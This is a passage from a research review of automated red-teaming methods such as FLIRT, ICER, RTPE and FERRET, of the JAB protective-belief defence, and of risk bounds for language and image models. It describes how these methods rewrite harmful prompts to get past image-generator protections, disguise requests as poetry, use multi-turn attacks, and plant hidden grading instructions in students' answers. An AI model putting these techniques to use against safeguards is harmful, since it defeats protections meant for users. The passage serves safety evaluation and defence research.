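RealToxicityPrompts uses the same inputs every time. Its prompts are the first halves of sentences from ordinary web pages, although Mehrabi and colleagues describe them as adversarially curated. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the dataset by drawing 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, and cutting each sentence in two. Of the resulting prompts, 21,744 were toxic and 77,272 were not, which helps explain why the unprotected models gave toxic responses less than 4% of the time.

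A rate that low can still matter to someone who uses a model often. If each response had an independent 3.5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 would be 59%.

BELIEVE made GPT-Neo worse, raising its toxic responses from 3.5% to 4.4%. With so many inputs, chance variation in the responses can't explain the difference, though another tuning run might have produced a better belief. GPT-Neo wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it may treat a warning about hateful language as the start of a text about hateful language. Bauer and colleagues' result for race had already shown that a protective instruction can backfire, and this can happen with newer models too. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model let through 67.2% of harmful requests without a safety warning and 82.4% with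 one, while two larger models let through fewer with the warning.

### Perspective API as guide and judge

As in the FLIRT experiments, the same classifier guides the search and measures its success. In JAB's defensive loop, however, the concern is toxic responses that the classifier misses. A belief could score well by steering the target towards hostile text that Perspective API rates as harmless. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the tool systematically misses implicit hate speech. The RealToxicityPrompts test isn't an independent check, because Perspective API scored those responses too.

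Perspective API's labels agreed with those of Gehman and colleagues on 80% of 100 texts written by the language model GPT-2. The 20% disagreement is much larger than the one or two points that separate the beliefs in most of JAB's comparisons, though errors that affected every belief equally would not change the ranking.

Perspective API has also changed over time, often without notice. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), they found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Such changes make JAB's percentages hard to compare with other papers', though they don't undermine comparisons within JAB if Mehrabi and colleagues scored all the methods at about the same time. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset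 Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to reproduce the percentages with the same tool.

### Whether the answers stay useful

JAB's score rewards only harmlessness, so a belief that made the target answer every question with the same bland sentence would score almost perfectly. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't measure whether the protected models still gave useful answers. The fall to 0.1% could therefore mean that GPT-Neo gave less harmful answers to hostile questions or that it stopped answering them. They list interpretability among JAB's advantages because the beliefs are in ordinary language, but they don't print the winning beliefs. Readers would need to see them, because BELIEVE sometimes favoured odd ones.

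Beliefs can change answers to harmless questions. Bauer and colleagues asked ChatGPT who the best soccer player is. Without a belief, it called the question subjective and named three male players as candidates. With a belief about gender equality, it replied that there is no single best player because gender doesn't define talent, and it named two women and a man. Some users might prefer that answer, but the belief shaped it as much as the question did.

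Later studies of protective instructions test for this side effect. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, wrote 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot and paired each with a harmless version to count needless refusals as well as violations. They found that a fixed protective reminder reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports better results from a safety instruction, which made all three models tested safer, though its effect on legitimate requests varied.

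### One belief for every input

JAB puts the same belief in front of an input whether it is a hostile question or a request for a recipe. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing the best belief for each input. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a system that similarly tailors the defence to the request. A classifier sends requests that look safe straight to the target. For the rest, a guard model writes a protective prompt that summarises the request, identifies the risky parts and tells the target how to respond. If another model rates the response as unsafe, the guard model tries again.

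In one test, this reduced the success rate of an automated attack on Gemini 3 Flash from 29.4% to 8.4%. Li and colleagues also measured the quality of answers to harmless requests. Their system is more demanding than JAB because it requires training the guard model's weights and making extra model calls for every suspicious request.

Other methods also tune one protective text against simulated attacks, as JAB does. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), which appeared two months after JAB, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that keeps the model's responses harmless. *AEGIS* (2025) works without gradients and protects AI graders from students' answers that contain hidden instructions to award a high mark. It improves the attack and the defence in turns, whereas JAB updates both in every iteration.

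The benefit of a safety instruction depends on the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested such instructions on AI agents and found that they changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point. DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, gained 5.5 points. Separate guardrails that check an agent's actions as it works helped all six models more than the instructions did. JAB's largest gain came on GPT-Neo, which had no safety training, so a similar instruction would probably do much less for a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

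## How researchers and Amazon have used the work

Amazon adapted FLIRT to test Nova, its family of commercial models, which includes text, image and video generators. Amazon (2025) describes the adaptation in a paragraph of *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*. Human evaluators first identify seed prompts that might lead a model to violate the company's objectives in areas such as safety, fairness and privacy. For each area, a red model receives some of these seeds with instructions and writes more prompts. Amazon evaluates the target model's responses, keeps the prompts that drew a prohibited response and uses them in the next round.

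In the published algorithm, the list of exemplars can change after every success, and in the image experiments it held four prompts. Amazon's version seems to gather successes over a whole round before it updates anything. The Nova report doesn't specify how many examples the red model is given, whether Amazon kept any of the four published update rules, or whether people or classifiers judge the responses. FLIRT's published success rates therefore don't reliably show how well Amazon's version works.

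Amazon also extended the tests to multi-turn conversations, multiple languages, and inputs and outputs in different media. It uses the same mechanism to look for false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. Neither *FLIRT* nor *JAB* measured false refusals.

The automated loop supplements human testing. Amazon's own analysts and subject experts developed more than 300 attack techniques, and an outside firm, ActiveFence, wrote over 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories. Other outside specialists tested whether Nova would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report gives neither a success rate nor a prompt count for the automated part, so readers can't judge how many of Nova's weaknesses it found. Amazon says it uses the loop because it scales and can be repeated efficiently. When red teaming of any kind exposes a risk, Amazon collects similar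 examples for further training. Separate models also screen Nova's inputs and outputs.

Amazon was still using the framework a year later. *Amazon Nova 2* (December 2025) reports that the company upgraded it for multilingual and multimodal tests, and for agentic tests, in which models carry out tasks using software tools. Amazon also adapted it to a speech model and to a model that generates both text and images. The findings led to changes before release, but the section on red teaming again gives no success rates. Use across two generations of models shows that Amazon's developers find the loop worth running. However, Amazon invented the framework, so this isn't an independent endorsement, and neither report compares it with another automated method.

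### Tests on image generators

Researchers outside Amazon have mostly used FLIRT as a baseline for newer methods. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed comparison. Its method, ICER, also shows a language model examples of earlier attacks, but its task is narrower. It takes a harmful prompt that a protected image generator has handled safely and rewrites it until the generator fails, while keeping the picture close to what the original prompt described.

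FLIRT discards an exemplar when a new one takes its place, whereas ICER keeps a growing database of successes and near misses and shows the model three of them at a time. It chooses them by Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing proven options against untested ones. Each example has two running totals, α for rewards and β for penalties, which both start at 1. ICER draws a random number for each example from the beta distribution with those totals and picks the three examples with the highest numbers. An example with rewards of 8 and penalties of 2 has α = 9 and β = 3, so its draws average 9/12, or 0.75. A new example's draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it will draw a higher number than the proven one a quarter of the time.

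Chin and colleagues started from 466 prompts about nudity and 216 about violence, all of which had failed against six protected versions of Stable Diffusion v1-4. They ran FLIRT's scoring strategy with the same red model as ICER and the same requirement to preserve the original meaning. The table gives the percentage of starting prompts that each method turned into a successful attack, along with the best result from six other baselines. SLD-MAX is the max setting of Safe Stable Diffusion.

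| Protection | Nudity: FLIRT | Nudity: best other baseline | Nudity: ICER | Violence: FLIRT | Violence: best other baseline | Violence: ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 34.6 | 33.1 | 48.7 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| SLD-MAX | 42.1 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 30.1 | 19.2 | 44.9 |
| Receler | 15.2 | 18.2 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 | 42.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 6.2 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 23.3 |
| SAFREE | 14.6 | 25.3 | 39.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 47.5 |
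| RECE | 24.0 | 21.1 | 29.6 | 6.0 | 36.6 | 58.1 |

ICER won all twelve comparisons, but FLIRT was the best or joint best of the seven baselines in six of them, even though three of the competing methods had access to the target's internals. These percentages are harder to inflate than those in *FLIRT* because they are shares of a fixed list of starting prompts, so a method would gain little by finding one strong prompt and repeating it. The comparison favours ICER in one respect, because FLIRT was designed to invent attacks freely, not to preserve the meaning of a given request.

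FLIRT still trailed ICER when Chin and colleagues ran both methods longer, until 300 iterations in a row had produced nothing new. FLIRT reached 47.9% on ESD and 14.8% on AdvUnlearn, compared with 60.9% and 27.3% for ICER. FLIRT's attacks were also less varied, in strategy as well as wording. When a language model sorted the successful prompts by strategy, FLIRT's fell under five labels but clustered so heavily on a few of them that the effective number of strategies was 2.4, compared with 5.4 for ICER.

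Chin and colleagues object that FLIRT depends on human-written exemplars and rules for updating them. ICER does need less human help, since its starting examples only show how to lengthen an image caption and contain no attacks. But their experiments also support FLIRT's idea of reusing past attacks. With three fixed, handwritten examples, ICER's red model succeeded on 15.2% of the nudity prompts against ESD. Drawing examples at random from the database of past attempts raised this to 43.4%, and Thompson sampling raised it to 48.7%, so most of the improvement came from reusing past attacks rather than from how they were chosen.

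Prompts that ICER found against four of the protected models also worked on commercial services, succeeding 35.6% of the time on DALL·E 3 and 41.4% on Midjourney. Chin and colleagues did not include FLIRT in this test, so we don't know whether its prompts would transfer as well. Their experiments, like FLIRT's, used NudeNet and Q16 both to guide the search and to judge its results.

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* compares FLIRT with ADVPIE, a method that looks for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful pictures. The comparison counts only such prompts as successes. The paper criticises FLIRT for relying on overtly harmful seeds, which it argues make subtler weaknesses harder to find. The objection is plausible, but FLIRT did better than ART, which doesn't use such seeds, on all four generators according to two of the three judges. ADVPIE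 had the best results overall.

The choice of judge affected success rates far more than the choice of method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLIRT's success rate was 50.1% when judged by Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, and 43.4% when judged by LLaVA Guard, a safety classifier. It was 1.3% when judged by Google's SafeSearch image filter. ART's rate similarly fell from 45.1% to 1.6%. SafeSearch may miss many unsafe images, or the other two may flag too many safe ones, and only human labels could show which. ADVPIE's advantage under Gemma 3 may also be inflated, because the same model guides its search.

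*GenBreak* makes the related criticism that automated red-teaming methods rewarded for harmful images often produce prompts that safety filters catch. It cites FLIRT as an example of automated red teaming but doesn't test it. FLIRT's low-toxicity objective was an early attempt to address this problem, but it made FLIRT considerably less effective on plain Stable Diffusion.

### Tests on language models

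The original text experiment used only GPT-Neo, which was not trained to refuse requests. In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested all four of FLIRT's update rules on seven language models, including GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 2 and Qwen-max. GPT-3.5 scored how unsafe each response was, and people reviewed the cases with middling scores.

Their own method, RTPE, gives the red model one successful prompt, one unsuccessful prompt and some poetry. The unsuccessful prompt is meant to stop the red model from merely copying its successes, and the poetry encourages it to hide harmful requests behind metaphor. The table compares their results with FLIRT's original ones. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of prompts, so a higher score means more varied prompts.

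| Method | Success on GPT-Neo in the original experiment (%) | Average success on seven models (%) | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 38.8 | 47 | 0.19 |
| LIFO | 46.2 | 32 | 0.14 |
| Scoring | 50.9 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 52.4 | 32 | 0.20 |
| RTPE | – | 67 | 0.49 |

Between the two experiments, FIFO went from worst to best of FLIRT's four update rules, and scoring-LIFO went from best to joint worst. Results from one model and one set of seeds are evidently a weak basis for choosing a rule. Scoring came second in both experiments, so it is the safest choice of the four for text.

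Scoring-LIFO had low diversity even though over 90% of its prompts in the image experiments were unique. It keeps all but one of its seeds for the whole run, so its prompts can differ in wording and still resemble those seeds. The similarity measure is more informative than the share of unique prompts for a developer who wants to find unfamiliar kinds of failure.

In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) compare FLIRT with a successor they developed at Meta, which combines a FLIRT-like search for opening prompts with follow-up turns, images and newly invented attack techniques. They ran the new method against Llama Maverick, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o, with Llama Guard as the judge. To make FLIRT comparable, they let it use the same attack techniques, including those with images.

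FLIRT succeeded 12.8%, 9.8% and 12.1% of the time on the three models, while FERRET, with three turns per conversation, succeeded 21.7%, 15.3% and 18.7% of the time. Most of FERRET's lead came from the extra turns. When both methods had a single turn against Llama Maverick, FERRET succeeded 13.7% of the time and FLIRT 12.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. FLIRT succeeded much less often here than on GPT-Neo, as one would expect against targets with safety training, though the prompts and the judge also differed.

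The Meta team also had trained experts label 250 single-turn attacks from each method. The experts confirmed violations in 15 of FERRET's (6%) and 12 of FLIRT's (4.8%). Mehrabi and her Meta colleagues take this as support for FERRET's superiority, but a difference of three conversations is too small to show that. People found far fewer violations in FLIRT's attacks than Llama Guard's rate of 12.8% would suggest. Automatic judging doesn't always overcount violations, though, since people found them in 27.4% of the longer FERRET conversations, more than Llama Guard did.

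Another of their experiments is relevant to FLIRT, which learns only from successes. FERRET keeps a log of every opening prompt it has tried. Against Llama Maverick, it succeeded 33.0% of the time when the red model was given only successful examples from the log, compared with 21.7% for a random mixture and 16.2% for failures alone. This seems to conflict with RTPE's use of failed prompts, but Li and colleagues included those partly for variety, and the FERRET experiment reports only success rates.

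*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025), which Mehrabi and Gupta co-wrote, describes an agent that learns during a conversation. The agent starts with a specific harmful goal and plans each turn using a running estimate of how the conversation is going. Afterwards, it reviews the exchange and stores what it has learned for future attempts. FLIRT doesn't need a specific goal, but it can't follow up when a target gives a partial answer.

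### Uptake of the two papers

Amazon released FLIRT's code around the time of the EMNLP conference. Users put their own seed prompts in a text file, and the sample command runs the greedy scoring rule for 1,000 iterations. The licence forbids commercial use, which makes the code less useful to other companies. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, recorded one star and no forks on GitHub, and the only proposed changes were five automatic updates to the code's dependencies. Those counts are old, and researchers can use code without starring it, forking it or proposing changes. Chin and colleagues, for instance, ran their baselines from the official implementations.

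JAB has received less attention than FLIRT. The follow-up papers on image and language models compare their methods with FLIRT but not with JAB, and the red-teaming sections of the Nova reports cite only FLIRT. This is probably partly because JAB is a defence, which is of little use as a baseline in a paper about a new attack. *JAB* was also a workshop paper with experiments on two small models, while *FLIRT* appeared at a main conference with results on several targets. Other researchers have neither confirmed nor refuted JAB's results.

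### From failure rates to bounds on risk

Attack effectiveness measures how often a particular search succeeds. It doesn't measure the chance that a conversation with the model will go wrong, because FLIRT chooses its prompts for their success and sends each one on its own. Qian Hu and Rahul Gupta, who co-wrote FLIRT, later worked with researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on C3LLM, a method that estimates this chance for whole conversations. Amazon Science's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes the method. The Nova 2 report lists what appears to be the same framework, under the name QRLLM, among its safety evaluations.

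C3LLM begins with a collection of prompts and links those that are related in meaning, which produces a network. A path through the network stands for a conversation in which a user moves from one question to a related one. The researchers then define several ways of sampling from it:

- *Random node with jailbreak* picks prompts independently, much as an ordinary benchmark does.
- *Graph path* follows the links. In one version the last prompt must come from a set of harmful targets.
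- *Adaptive with rejection* adjusts its route as it goes, imitating an attacker who steers towards a harmful answer.

The target model responds to each sampled sequence, and a judge based on ChatGPT decides whether the responses are catastrophic. If k of n sampled conversations are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a range for p, the true probability that a conversation sampled this way is harmful. For 95% confidence, the lower end is the value of p at which k or more harmful conversations would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer would.

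If none of 50 conversations is harmful, for example, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, about 7.1%. With no harmful conversations in 1,000, the upper end falls to about 0.4%. A small test can therefore find no harmful conversations even when the risk is substantial, and reporting only a 0% success rate would hide that possibility.

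The same calculation wouldn't be valid for FLIRT's results because it requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, and each of FLIRT's successes can change the prompts that follow. A thousand FLIRT prompts that are mostly copies of one another contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had lower risks than Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on questions about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. Amazon Science attributes Nova Premier's results largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound on cybercrime risk exceeded 70% with independently sampled prompts, so an attacker would hardly need to plan a conversation carefully.

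These bounds hold only for the chosen prompts and sampling methods, and they account for chance in sampling but not for the judge's mistakes. They also describe an average over conversations, so a model with a very low upper bound could still fail almost every time on one unusual prompt. A random sample would probably miss that prompt, but a search like FLIRT might find it.
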